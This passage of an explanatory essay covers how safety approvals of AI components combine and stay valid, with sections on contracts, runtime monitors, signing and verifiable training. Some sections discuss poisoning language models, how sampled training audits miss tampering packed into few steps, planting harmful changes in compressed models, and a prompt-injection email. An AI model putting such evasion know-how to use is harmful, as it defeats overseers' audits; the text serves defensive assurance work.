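Ordinary software can also fail when its parts are combined, but programmers limit these failures by dividing programs into modules with stated functions. Wu and colleagues point out that learned models rarely behave like modules because nobody has specified exactly what they do. Contracts are meant to provide that specification. Without a specification, the rest of the system comes to depend on whatever a model happens to do, including its mistakes.

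*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) compares AI supply chains to a "blended soup", a comparison taken from earlier work. Once a soup is blended, nobody can remove one ingredient or be sure which one tastes wrong. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the soup with Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when joined, and defines a system as not modular if different ingredients or steps could have produced the same final component. This happens when specialist models are merged by averaging their weights. An average change of +1 in a weight could come from two specialists that changed it by +3 and −1, or from two that both changed it by +1.

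Components stored in separate files can still affect one another when the system runs. A language model receives its standing instructions, the notes from its memory and the descriptions of its tools as one long text, and any sentence in that text can affect how the model interprets the others.

Neumann and Singh give a hypothetical example of a workplace chatbot whose components come from several companies. An employee writes to it, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and another model writes a response to a crisis. A moment of stress leads to a formal report, though each component did roughly what its maker intended. Auditing one component would miss this failure, and auditing the whole chatbot might reveal the report but not which step caused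 it. The paper has no experiments, but the failure is plausible.

Neumann and Singh also accept that some parts remain separate enough to audit individually, and there are good reasons to keep them separate. Hopkins and colleagues note that modularity helps people trace failures and decide who is liable. The four-way comparison also depends on modularity, because Zhang and colleagues could attribute a failure to a combination only by switching each update on and off. Their tests of single updates were useful too, since in the banking tasks the first three runs ruled out 443 of 600 pairs before anyone had to examine the combination.

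The hospital can keep this advantage by storing its two adapters in separate files and loading one at a time instead of merging them. If the assistant starts to miss fractures, the software team can rerun the same X-rays once without the adapter, once without the memory, and once with last month's encoder, to see which change fixes the fault. It can then put the old part back while the maker works on a new one.

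## Under what conditions do approvals of parts add up?

Keeping components separate helps the hospital trace a fault after it happens. To know beforehand that approved components will work together, the hospital needs a contract for each one that states what the component guarantees and which assumptions about its inputs and surroundings must hold for that guarantee. If the contracts are compatible, the hospital can derive a guarantee for the whole assistant without testing every combination. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning.

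### Chaining two guarantees

Suppose the hospital adds a small classifier to its image encoder to list the findings in each X-ray, and the language model writes its report from that list. Consider three statements:

- A: the image is a frontal chest X-ray of an adult.
- G: the list includes every collapsed lung with a gap wider than two centimetres.
- P: the report mentions every such collapsed lung.

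The auditor approves the encoder and its classifier under the contract "if A, then G", and the language model under the contract "if G, then P". When an X-ray that satisfies A arrives, the encoder's contract gives G, and the language model's contract then gives P. The pair therefore has the contract "if A, then P", although nobody has examined the two together. In symbols:

⟨A⟩ encoder ⟨G⟩ and ⟨G⟩ language model ⟨P⟩ together give ⟨A⟩ pair ⟨P⟩

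The encoder's contract must guarantee at least as much as the language model's contract assumes. If the encoder's maker guarantees only that the list includes gaps wider than three centimetres, the list might omit a gap of 2.5 centimetres, and P no longer follows. A guarantee for gaps wider than one centimetre would be more than enough. The hospital can spot such a mismatch by reading the contracts before it installs anything. It can also swap in any other encoder that meets the same contract without approving the language model again. But it still has to make sure that A holds, for example by keeping children's X-rays out of the system.

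For ordinary software, programmers can state exactly when approvals of parts add up. *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program whose two parts are written in different programming languages. One part stores data in ten numbered slots and asks the other for a slot number, which is the remainder after dividing a key by ten. The calculation is safe if the divisor isn't zero, and the remainder is always smaller than the divisor, so the program never looks for a slot that doesn't exist. The researchers verified the parts separately and then proved that the combined program was safe.

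### When components depend on each other

The two parts of that program also call each other, which Wu and colleagues say makes verification much more complicated. The reasoning can become circular. Suppose the hospital's language model writes correct reports whenever the notes in its memory are correct, and the memory contains correct notes whenever the reports are correct. Both contracts would hold even if every note and every report were wrong, so together they don't guarantee that any of them are correct.

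The argument is circular unless the notes are correct at the start and each guarantee depends only on earlier events. If the notes are correct on Monday morning, Monday's reports are correct, so the notes the assistant adds that night are correct too. The same reasoning applies to every later day.

This argument fails after a single mistake, because one wrong report puts a wrong note into the memory, and the contracts guarantee nothing about later reports that use that note. If 0.2 per cent of reports are wrong and the assistant writes 100 a day, the first wrong note will appear after about five days on average. The hospital could store only notes that a doctor has confirmed, so that the memory no longer depends on the assistant being right.

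### Adding failure rates

Learned components rarely meet a contract every time, but their failure rates can be added. Suppose the encoder breaks its contract for 0.1 per cent of X-rays and the language model for 0.2 per cent. Out of 100,000 X-rays, the encoder fails on 100 and the language model on 200, so at most 300 reports are affected. If E₁ and E₂ are the two kinds of failure, then

P(E₁ or E₂) = P(E₁) + P(E₂) − P(both) ≤ 0.1% + 0.2% = 0.3%

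The failures don't have to be independent. If the encoder fails only on X-rays where the language model fails too, the total is 200 instead of 300, which is still within the limit. By the same reasoning, a system of fifty components that each fail 0.1 per cent of the time fails at most 5 per cent of the time. Assuming independence would only lower that maximum to 4.9 per cent.

Adding the parts' failure rates does depend on other assumptions, including that every failure of the system involves at least one broken contract. That assumption failed when two updates, each acceptable on its own, together gave Bob access to a bank account. Each update had a failure rate of zero, so the sum would have been zero even though the system failed.

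Each component's failure rate must also hold for the inputs it receives inside the host. If some inputs are 20 times as common in the hospital as in the language model's tests, the limit on the model's failure rate rises from 0.2 to 4 per cent, and the limit for the pair rises to 4.1 per cent. Each rate must also count once per use, so a component that the assistant consults ten times per question contributes ten times its failure rate.

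Adding up components' test results requires many tests. To keep the failure rate of a fifty-component system below 0.1 per cent, each component must fail at most 0.002 per cent of the time, and showing this under the 3/n rule takes 150,000 clean tests per component. Even that is too few, because each limit has only 95 per cent confidence and the auditor needs all fifty to hold at once. Raising the confidence of each to 99.9 per cent keeps the overall confidence at 95 per cent but changes the rule to about 6.9/n. Each component then needs about 345,000 clean tests, or about 17 million for all fifty, whereas testing the assembled system directly would take 3,000. Approving parts by testing therefore makes most sense when many systems will share them, or when a proof can replace some of the tests.

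### Keeping an aircraft on the taxiway

Boeing's experimental taxiing system is a good test of these ideas because it contains a neural network and a feedback loop. The network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate how far the plane is from the taxiway's centre line and at what angle it is pointing. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead, the plane moves, and the camera takes another picture. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) set out to prove that the plane would stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

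The researchers could not analyse every image the camera might produce, so they first analysed the rest of the system without the camera and network. They confirmed that the controller would keep a simplified model of the plane safe if the network's estimates were always right. Then they allowed the estimates to be wrong in any way and used a program to work backwards from each possible failure to the estimates that could lead to it. Assuming that the network never produces those estimates is enough to keep the plane safe, and no weaker assumption would be.

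For example, suppose the plane is well to the right of the centre line and pointing right, so it has to turn left. In the coarsest version of the model, the network can give nine reports, and three of them make the controller turn left. In one of these three, the network wrongly places the plane in the centre but correctly reports that it is pointing right. The contract allows this mistake because the controller still turns left.

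The researchers proved that any network that obeys this assumption keeps the modeled plane safe. They could not prove that TaxiNet obeys it, so they turned it into a monitor that reads the network's estimates while the plane moves and aborts if the estimates violate the assumption. A model checker confirmed that the modeled system with the monitor never broke either safety rule.

The monitor works without access to the plane's true position because the model plane starts on the centre line and responds to every command in a fixed way, so the commands determine its position. The guarantee would not cover a real plane that skidded or drifted in the wind. The monitor will also almost certainly abort eventually, although this takes longer with a more accurate network. Stopping may be acceptable for a taxiing plane, but an assistant that always stopped eventually would be frustrating to use.

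The same group's *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) had estimated how often the loop would fail. It replaced the camera and network with a table of probabilities based on 11,108 images. For example, when the plane was pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet classified it as pointing straight 67.5 per cent of the time, left 30.4 per cent and right 2.1 per cent. From this table, a program calculated the probability that the plane would leave the taxiway within a given number of steps. TaxiNet placed the plane within the safe limits in every image, yet the plane could still leave the taxiway after a series of ordinary errors. An auditor who checked only whether each estimate was within the safe limits would have missed this.

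The calculation assumes that the images are representative and that conditions stay the same. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports that TaxiNet's estimates of the plane's angle were right for 91.25 per cent of bright images but only 53.87 per cent of dark ones. The paper therefore uses a separate table for each condition and combines the results in order. The total failure probability is the probability of failure on the first stretch of taxiway plus the probability of failure on the next, which is calculated from the plane's possible positions at the end of the first.

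Suppose a plane leaves the taxiway on a bright stretch 1 per cent of the time, finishes the stretch in the centre 90 per cent of the time and finishes it off-centre 9 per cent of the time. On the dark stretch that follows, it fails 0.5 per cent of the time if it starts in the centre and 10 per cent of the time if it starts off-centre. The total failure rate is 1% + 0.90 × 0.5% + 0.09 × 10% = 2.35%. An auditor who tested the dark stretch only with centred planes would have calculated 1.5 per cent. An auditor could easily make the same mistake in the hospital by testing the language model on tidy, human-written lists of findings instead of the encoder's lists.

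### A calculus for safety records

Most AI developers have test scores rather than models of this kind. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes a way to combine such scores automatically. Each dataset, model or tool gets a machine-readable record that lists a safety property, its measured value, the test conditions, and a hash identifying the exact file. Rules then determine how these records change when developers train on a dataset, combine components or update them.

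Zhao demonstrates the idea on a chatbot that answers questions from a store of 8,000 documents with an accuracy score of 0.95. The store's owner adds 2,000 documents with a score of 0.80, and a weighted average gives the combined store a score of 0.92. Another rule makes one claim depend on others, so that a score for finding the right documents counts only if the model's training finished properly. If a required record is missing or a score is too low, the system blocks the release.

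Zhao does not prove that these rules are sound, so users have to trust both the rules and the scores. The average of 0.92 is correct for the store, but if half of the users' questions concern the new documents, the relevant figure is 0.875. Zhao also suggests that when two models vote on answers, the pair should get the lower of their two robustness scores, and calls this conservative. With scores of 0.8 and 0.6, that gives 0.6. But if the pair succeeds only when both models are right, their failure rates of 20 and 40 per cent could add up to 60 per cent, leaving a score of 0.4.

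The records could still help the hospital by revealing a missing test or an unapproved file. Zhao also recognises that some properties don't carry over from one component to another. A dataset gets a yes-or-no check that it contains no personal information, while the model trained on it gets a score for how well it resists attacks that try to work out which examples it trained on. Somebody has to run those attacks, because no rule can calculate the score from the dataset's record.

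### Proving that each action is allowed

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, prove their central claims with computer-checked proofs. They do this by applying the contract to an AI agent's actions rather than its internals. Before the agent can use a tool, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action will keep to the contract under every outcome the tool's description allows. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is valid. Nobody has to trust the agent, which must find the proof. That may be hard, but the Airlock can easily check the result.

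In their example, an agent arranges a family's trip. It may commit at most €2,000, send a passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7. If it has already committed €900, it can prove that a hotel costing up to €900 fits the budget, but no valid proof exists for one costing €1,200. When an email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, the Airlock can refuse without recognising the email as an attack, because the action breaks the contract.

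According to the main theorem, the contract holds at every moment for any agent, including a malicious one. In the hospital, a rule that no scan goes ahead without a doctor's recorded order would stop the assistant from booking an unordered CT scan, no matter which updates had led it to try. This guarantee depends on seven assumptions, none of which requires the agent to behave well.

| Assumption | What the hospital would have to trust |
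|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | The proof-checking software |
| Tool descriptions cover every possible effect | The booking tool makes no change that its description leaves out |
| The system starts within the rules, and its own control steps keep to them | The start-up and shutdown procedures |
| The Airlock runs as designed | Nobody can alter a booking after the check |
| Records match the world | A recorded order really came from a doctor |
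| The rules provide the protection people want | Requiring an order is enough to prevent unwanted scans |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The assistant has no other route to the booking system |

Ciliberto and colleagues also prove a condition under which separate approvals can be combined. Developers can verify a payment module and a booking module separately and reuse both proofs if running one never causes a change that the other's proof ruled out. Keeping separate records isn't enough. For example, a shop might charge an earlier payment while the agent is booking a hotel, so the payment module's proof has to allow for charges that arrive while the module is idle. The condition covers this kind of interaction, which simple chaining ignores, but somebody has to check it for each combination.

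The researchers have not yet evaluated the system in practice. They expect AI provers to find many of the proofs, but it is not yet clear whether agents can find them quickly enough and at a reasonable cost. People may also write the wrong contract. For example, a travel contract could require a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, and the agent could satisfy every clause by booking a useless trip.

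### The missing specification

All of this seems to require a full statement of what a model should do, which nobody has for a general-purpose model. Developers train such models on examples because they can't write down the right answer to every question. Păsăreanu and colleagues list the lack of formal specifications among the main obstacles to verifying neural networks, and TaxiNet has a far simpler job than a language model.

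The best reply is that the host may need only a narrow contract. The taxiing assumption came from the controller and the plane, so it would be the same for any network in TaxiNet's place. *Trust by design* (Fettke and Reisig, 2026) gives an even simpler example from a company's refund department. It divides the department into six modules and chains one property of each to prove that every claim ends in approval or rejection, without modelling how the deciding module decides. A language model could make the decisions, as long as it always chose one of the two. The host could enforce this at the boundary, where Drexler also looked for control, by passing the claim to a person if the model gave any other answer. But the proof would not show that the model had approved the right claims.

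Narrow contracts therefore work well for actions such as sending a file, making a payment or booking a scan, because a program can often recognise a forbidden one. They are much less useful for controlling the content of a report. A language model that mentioned a collapsed lung in every report would satisfy P. The hospital could add a rule against false alarms, but it would then need similar rules for every other disease, and no simple program can check from an X-ray whether the report obeys them.

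Ciliberto and colleagues handle such judgements by letting the parties appoint an expert, which can be another AI model, and agree to treat its verdict as true. If the hospital appointed a second model to check reports, a valid proof would show that the assistant had followed the checker's verdicts, but not that those verdicts were correct. The hospital would still have to measure how often the checker was wrong on the hospital's own patients and add that rate to the sum.

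## When does an approval stop being valid?

Those error rates apply only to the versions of the assistant and checker that the hospital tested. If someone replaces either one, the hospital no longer has error rates for the system it is using. So it needs a way to tell whether the installed components are still the approved ones, and a plan for what to retest when they are not.

### Checking that the file is the same

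If the approval records the encoder's cryptographic hash, the hospital can compare it with the hash of its own copy before loading it. Changing one bit of one weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

A digital signature links the hash to its signer. The signer signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The maker can sign to show that it released the file, and the auditor can sign the same hash to show which file it examined. If the settings and the program that runs the model are separate files, the auditor should sign those too.

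Signing is now practical for large models. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) provides free tools for signing models of any size and format. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes work to add signing to Google's Kaggle. When it released the standard, OpenSSF (2025) promised that organisations could verify the "integrity, provenance, and trustworthiness" of models. However, a valid signature does not show that a model is trustworthy, just as the SolarWinds update was validly signed but contained malicious code.

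Other records describe what went into a model. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a note for developers by ralphbean, distinguishes signatures from provenance attestations, which describe how the model was built, and from bills of materials, which list its datasets, base models and software. If a public X-ray collection turned out to contain mislabelled images, the hospital could use the bills of materials to find which of its components had been trained on them.

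*Attesting LLM Pipelines* proposes signed records, tied to the hash of the finished model, that list the data, code, software versions, training settings and type of chip. The hash prevents anyone from reusing a record for a different file, but the maker could still have signed a false record.

### Proving how a model was trained

In 2024, the security company Mithril and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, wrote that a developer had no technical means of proving to anyone else how it had trained a model (Aguirre and Millet, 2024, *Verifiable Training of AI Models*). Publishing the data and code doesn't solve the problem, because training twice with the same data and code can give different weights. An auditor who repeated the training at great expense and got different weights would not know whether the developer had lied.

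Their own solution relies on a security chip found in most servers. The chip measures the software on the machine, so any tampering shows up, and ties the training data and procedure to the resulting weights. The prototype worked only for fine-tuning, with public data and on one company's cloud service. They suggest the solution could show that fine-tuning introduced no backdoor, but they also list detecting poisoned data and models as an unsolved problem. The second statement seems right, because a certificate that a model was trained on certain data is no evidence that the data was harmless.

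Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for evidence in the weights themselves. The maker gives the auditor its data, its code and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. For a training example d and a saved copy W, the auditor calculates

M(d, W) = average error on unseen examples − error on d

This score is high if the model has partly memorised d. Researchers found that in language models, the score peaks just after the model trains on an example and then fades. For a saved copy, it should therefore be highest on the most recent batch of training data. This pattern breaks if the maker has faked some of the copies or joined two training runs together.

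The maker also has to derive the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one document would then reshuffle all the data, which makes it very hard to invent a false training history that produces the same weights. Checking 1 per cent of the data takes about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original training.

This method is weak at detecting data secretly added to training, because an auditor can't test whether a model remembers a document without knowing that the document exists. Repeating part of the training can reveal additions, but only if the auditor picks the right part. Choi and colleagues say the method can miss modest additions confined to a few stretches of training and can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

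Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, deal with additions by recording every training step. A program on the maker's computers stores a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after each step, along with a hash of the data, and repeats a random 1 per cent of the steps to check whether the results match. With this program running, training a model with two billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long. The program detected added, removed and substituted data with near certainty when the amounts were those that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning.

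Those experiments spread the changes evenly over the training run. If a program repeats each step with probability p, and the maker has tampered with k steps, the chance that it misses all of them is about (1 − p)ᵏ. A draft internet standard by Sharif cites research in which around 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a language model. With p at 1 per cent, the program would miss them all about 8 per cent of the time if they were spread over 250 steps, and about 90 per cent of the time if they were packed into ten, though packing them might also do less lasting damage. The method also depends on the maker being unable to forge the recording program, which runs on the maker's own machines.

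Cryptographic proofs could make that assumption unnecessary. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each update used the declared data and weights, without revealing either. It recommends starting with adapters, because training them changes only a small part of the model. *OVIG* (2026) still considers such proofs too resource-intensive and difficult for the routine training of large models.

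The medical software company in the hospital example has a more immediate problem, because its adapter learned from confidential radiology reports. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests that the two sides use a computing cluster that has no outside connection and keeps no data afterwards. The auditor's program could check the reports there, and the auditor would receive only hashes and the verdict. An auditing agent could also read the training data there, which would help it find hidden behaviour that agents rarely find without that data.

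### Checking a model that someone else runs

None of this tells the hospital which model answers when it rents one over a network. If the weights are public, an auditor can run a copy and compare its answers with the provider's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from both sources. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which the two have the same character, then calculate

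difference = average within A + average within B − 2 × average between A and B

Assume that two answers from the same source match in 12 places on average. If answers from different sources also match in 12 places on average, the difference is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they match in only nine, the difference is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. The auditor then checks whether a difference this large could easily arise by chance.

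In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. The outputs of 11 services differed from those of the weights Meta published, some by as much as a different model's would. Each test cost less than a dollar. Compressed weights or different settings could explain the differences, so the results don't show that anyone cheated. The size of the difference only moderately predicted how much accuracy on programming problems had changed.

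*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined three unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Of 24 models on offer, 11 failed a test of whether they were the model advertised. The official version of Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly, while the resold versions managed about 37 per cent. A hospital is unlikely to buy from such a service, but one of its suppliers might. Zhang and colleagues add that passing the test once doesn't show that a service will keep using the same model.

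Later studies found that the earlier tests wrongly flagged honest providers too often. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that the standing instructions a provider adds can change a model's wording enough to fail a text-based test. It therefore compares which tools a model chooses, because small changes to the prompt rarely affect that choice. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for any shift that affects all the answers together, then looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to give. On 26 honest services, it raised a false alarm in at most 6.9 per cent of audits.

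With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* usually detected when a provider sent a tenth of them to a different model. Two earlier tests, adjusted to tolerate the same legitimate variation, never did. But with ordinary user settings, *API-TAIL* never detected when a tenth of the answers came from the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform. When a quarter of the answers did, it detected the substitution only 7 per cent of the time.

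For a hospital, tolerance of honest variation is partly a drawback. These tests are designed to detect cheating by providers, but the hospital needs to know whether the assistant still behaves as it did when the auditor approved it. A provider could honestly change the standing instructions and still make that approval out of date. The hospital should therefore use the stricter kind of test and, if it raises an alarm, test again without accusing the provider of cheating.

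If the provider has never published the weights, the auditor has no independent copy to compare with. The auditor can instead save a large sample of answers on the day of approval and compare new answers with those, as Gao and colleagues suggest for detecting changes over time. This could show that something had changed since that day, but not which model the provider was using at the time.

### Changes that call for a new examination

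A hash detects any change to a file but no change outside it, so as a test of whether an approval is still valid, it is sometimes too strict and sometimes far too lenient. Saving the same weights in a different format changes the hash but need not change any of the model's answers, and an auditor can confirm this by comparing the weight values. Giving an assistant access to a booking system could have serious consequences, but it doesn't change the hash of any weight file.

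| Change | Do the weight files change? | What to examine again |
|---|---|---|
| Compression to lower precision | Yes | The original tests, comparing the two versions case by case |
| Fine-tuning or a new adapter | Yes, or there is an extra file | Task performance, bias, refusals and general conduct; any certificate for the old representation |
| A new hospital or patient group | No | The mix of inputs; failure rates for any kind that has become more common |
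| New tools or standing instructions | No | What the assistant can now do; tests with and without the change, and in combination with other recent changes |
| Learning in use | Only if training continues | Each batch of new weights or notes, before the assistant relies on it |

Compression is the easiest of these changes to underestimate, because average scores can hide its effects. Suppose the compressed encoder makes the assistant miss 20 tumours it used to find, and find 20 others it used to miss. The average would be the same, but an auditor would want to know whether the 20 new misses had anything in common. Sharif also cites an experiment in which attackers had an 88.7 per cent success rate at planting harmful changes in compressed models that then passed standard security checks. The draft standard therefore covers signatures for compressed weights as well as the originals.

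Fine-tuning requires the broadest re-examination because its effects are hard to confine. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples of computer code and then asked it to continue passages from Wikipedia. After only 42 training steps, their test could distinguish the fine-tuned model from the original more than half the time. The new answers weren't necessarily worse, but an integrator can't skip the tests on other subjects just because the new data was only about code.

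Moving a component to a new host doesn't change the component itself, so people may forget that the move affects its approval. If the original approval listed its conditions, such as frontal X-rays of adults from certain scanners, a hospital can compare those conditions with its own before paying for new tests.

### Approving changes in advance

A full examination after every change would discourage useful updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers avoid some of these examinations by submitting a predetermined change control plan with the original application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application. A 2022 law provides for this, and the FDA explains its approach in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024; current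 version August 2025).

The plan has three parts. The first describes each change, including how often it will happen, whether software will make it automatically, and whether it will be the same at every hospital. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with pass marks fixed beforehand. The third assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA recommends that the plan cover a limited number of specific changes, each linked to a particular test.

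For example, the maker of an X-ray encoder sold as part of a medical device might plan to retrain it for two new brands of scanner. The maker would specify how many images it needed from each brand and what share of collapsed lungs the device had to find. It could release the retrained version if it met that standard, but releasing a version that fell short would probably break the law.

A plan can't change what the device is for. The FDA also thinks most changes to which conditions or patients the device covers are too hard to judge in advance, although a manufacturer may be able to plan improvements for a particular group within the original population. A plan to extend an adult X-ray system to children would therefore be unlikely to qualify. These limits make sense because nobody can set a sensible pass mark for an unstudied use.

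The FDA reports strong interest in these plans, but it isn't clear how many devices have one. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* counts more than 1,247 authorised AI devices by mid-2025, many of which predate the guidance.

At least one manufacturer has updated a diagnostic product this way. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a new version of Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same overall targets as the original for detecting the disease and avoiding false alarms. No patient could appear in both the training and test data. The manufacturer also had to confirm that the update was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

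This is a sensible procedure, but one case can't show how well the plans work in general. Comparing each update only with the previous version can also allow a slow decline, because "no worse" in such tests normally means worse by no more than a small margin. If the margin were 2 percentage points, ten updates could each pass while detection in one group fell from 90 to 70 per cent. The fixed overall targets might not reveal this if the group was small. An auditor can prevent such a decline by comparing every update with the originally approved version as well as the latest one.

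### Components that keep learning

Some components could keep learning from every patient. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises concern that such a device could drift from the version the FDA reviewed. The FDA is still willing to consider plans for automatic updates, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far these updates can go. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a society of surgeons, is more enthusiastic, and argues that the plans make continuous learning easier to regulate without weakening patient protection.

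Whether a hospital can test every new version of an AI assistant that writes X-ray reports depends largely on how fast the assistant changes. Suppose the hospital wants 95 per cent confidence that each version fails on no more than 0.1 per cent of X-rays. After n tests with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at that confidence is about 3/n, so each version needs 3,000 clean tests. If the assistant writes 100 reports a day and a doctor checks them all, collecting 3,000 new cases takes a month. With weekly updates, each version would have only 700 new cases, and the limit would be about 0.4 per cent. With daily updates, it would have 100, and the limit would be 3 per cent. The hospital could reuse old cases, but they become weaker evidence once developers have used the results to choose or improve updates.

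Automatic learning also produces many candidates, and some bad ones will pass by luck. If each of 20 bad updates has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A plan for automatic updates should therefore limit the number of attempts or require stronger evidence after each failure.

Researchers have proposed ways to check the updates themselves. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses cryptographic proofs to show which batches of data an update used, so the hospital could reject an update trained on unapproved records. *SciCheck* (2026) has the trainer commit to a saved copy of the model after each pass through the data, which makes it harder to alter the training record later. Both methods check only the training process, so the hospital would still have to test how each version behaves.

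They also work better with occasional large updates than with constant small ones. The method of Choi and colleagues can handle a series of large batches, but not a model that learns from each case as it arrives, because nobody can fix the order of data that doesn't exist yet. The hospital could therefore keep the approved encoder frozen while its maker trains a copy on the month's new X-rays, and switch to the copy only after it passes. This would delay each improvement by about a month.

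The memory of past cases needs a similar rule, even though adding a note changes no weights. Each evening, the software team could add the day's confirmed notes to a copy of the memory, then ask the assistant a fixed set of questions twice, once with the old memory and once with the new one. If any important answer got worse, the team would keep the old memory until someone found the note that caused the problem.

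## How do other industries and AI law approve parts made by someone else?

Other industries also buy software from suppliers who don't know exactly how the buyer will use it. Aircraft makers and carmakers have ways to reuse a supplier's safety evidence, so they don't have to start again with every new model. But the company that builds the finished product must still show that all of it is safe.

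### Accepting aircraft software once

Until 2004, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had no procedure for a company that made an aircraft operating system to transfer accepted evidence directly from one customer's project to another's. The company had to resubmit the evidence and repeat the work, or trace everything back through earlier approvals. The FAA introduced a voluntary procedure in *Reusable Software Components* (2004), which it still lists as active.

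For each objective in DO-178B, a standard for airborne software, the supplier states whether the component meets it fully, partly or not at all. The supplier also states its assumptions, its evidence, and what the integrator still has to do. For example, the supplier might assume that every integrator will use the same compiler. An integrator who uses a different one can't claim credit for the objectives that depend on that assumption.

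The FAA reviews these claims while certifying a product that uses the component, and it issues an acceptance letter for the component only after approving that product. Later integrators can use the component without another FAA review of its data, as long as they leave it unchanged, stay within the limits in the letter, and their use of it raises no new safety concerns.

The letter must stress that acceptance in one project is not approval in any other. Each integrator must confirm that the supplier's assumptions hold and run the tests that the supplier couldn't, which cover timing, memory use, and how the component exchanges data and control with the rest of the software. The FAA warns that a reusable component is unlikely to meet every objective by itself.

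After the sale, the supplier must also keep a list of everyone who uses the component and set up a way for them to share reports of problems. It may keep its source code in escrow, where customers can consult it without receiving a copy, but the FAA must be able to inspect everything.

The hospital would benefit from a similar arrangement. If another hospital found that the X-ray encoder misread images from a certain scanner, the maker could warn all its customers. But the maker of a freely downloadable encoder usually doesn't know who uses it.

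### Approval in stages

Many aircraft now run several functions on shared computers, whereas older designs gave each function its own box. The FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013) adopts the stages that the industry standard DO-297 sets out for approving such a system. The first stage covers the modules, such as the computing platform, the second covers each application that runs on them, the third covers the platform with all its applications, and the last covers installation in the aircraft. The FAA won't accept anything at a later stage until the agency has accepted all the parts it depends on.

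The main benefit is that an aircraft maker can add a new application without seeking acceptance for the existing ones again. This works only if the new application can't disturb the others. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore relies on "robust partitioning" in *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018). This means isolation that holds even when hardware fails or a program contains design errors. For example, if a program that displays maps demands too much memory, the program that controls cabin pressure must still get its share.

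Each module also has a "usage domain", an exhaustive list of the conditions its users must respect. These conditions resemble the assumptions in assume-guarantee reasoning, and partitioning helps ensure that some of them hold. When the conditions are met and the partitioning works, EASA calls the system "composable", because adding an application doesn't invalidate what engineers have already verified about the others.

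The FAA and EASA differ over how far an approval can be reused. The FAA issues acceptance letters for modules and applications but never for a whole system, and any change to a component invalidates its letter. It may issue a letter for a generic part, such as an operating system, before it certifies the aircraft, but only if there is an actual aircraft project. EASA considers such letters "not feasible" under its rules. A European manufacturer can reuse evidence from an earlier aircraft, but it can claim formal credit only from a separate authorisation for the equipment.

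Even that authorisation doesn't show that a platform is technically suitable for a particular system. A draft FAA replacement for the 2013 guidance, *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, also bases formal credit on equipment authorisations. Both regulators leave the company applying for approval responsible for integration, so they differ more in the paperwork they require than in who has to prove what.

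### Car parts developed out of context

Car suppliers often develop a part before they know which car it will go into. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The standard's volume of guidelines (ISO, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2018) includes examples for a complete system, a hardware component and a software component.

*Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), an article by the testing company Intertek, explains that the supplier replaces the missing information about the car with justified assumptions. These cover how the carmaker will use the part, such as its time limits and the car's other safety mechanisms, and the part's surroundings, such as electrical conditions and communication protocols. The supplier derives safety requirements from these assumptions and shows that the part meets them. According to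 Intertek, a safety manual then gives the carmaker instructions for integrating, configuring and testing the part. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, likewise describes the manual as a list of constraints and required activities.

Suppose a supplier makes a sensor that reports its own faults, and the supplier assumes the car will respond within 10 milliseconds. If the car takes 50, it could be unsafe even if the sensor meets all its requirements. The carmaker would have to speed up the response or choose another sensor.

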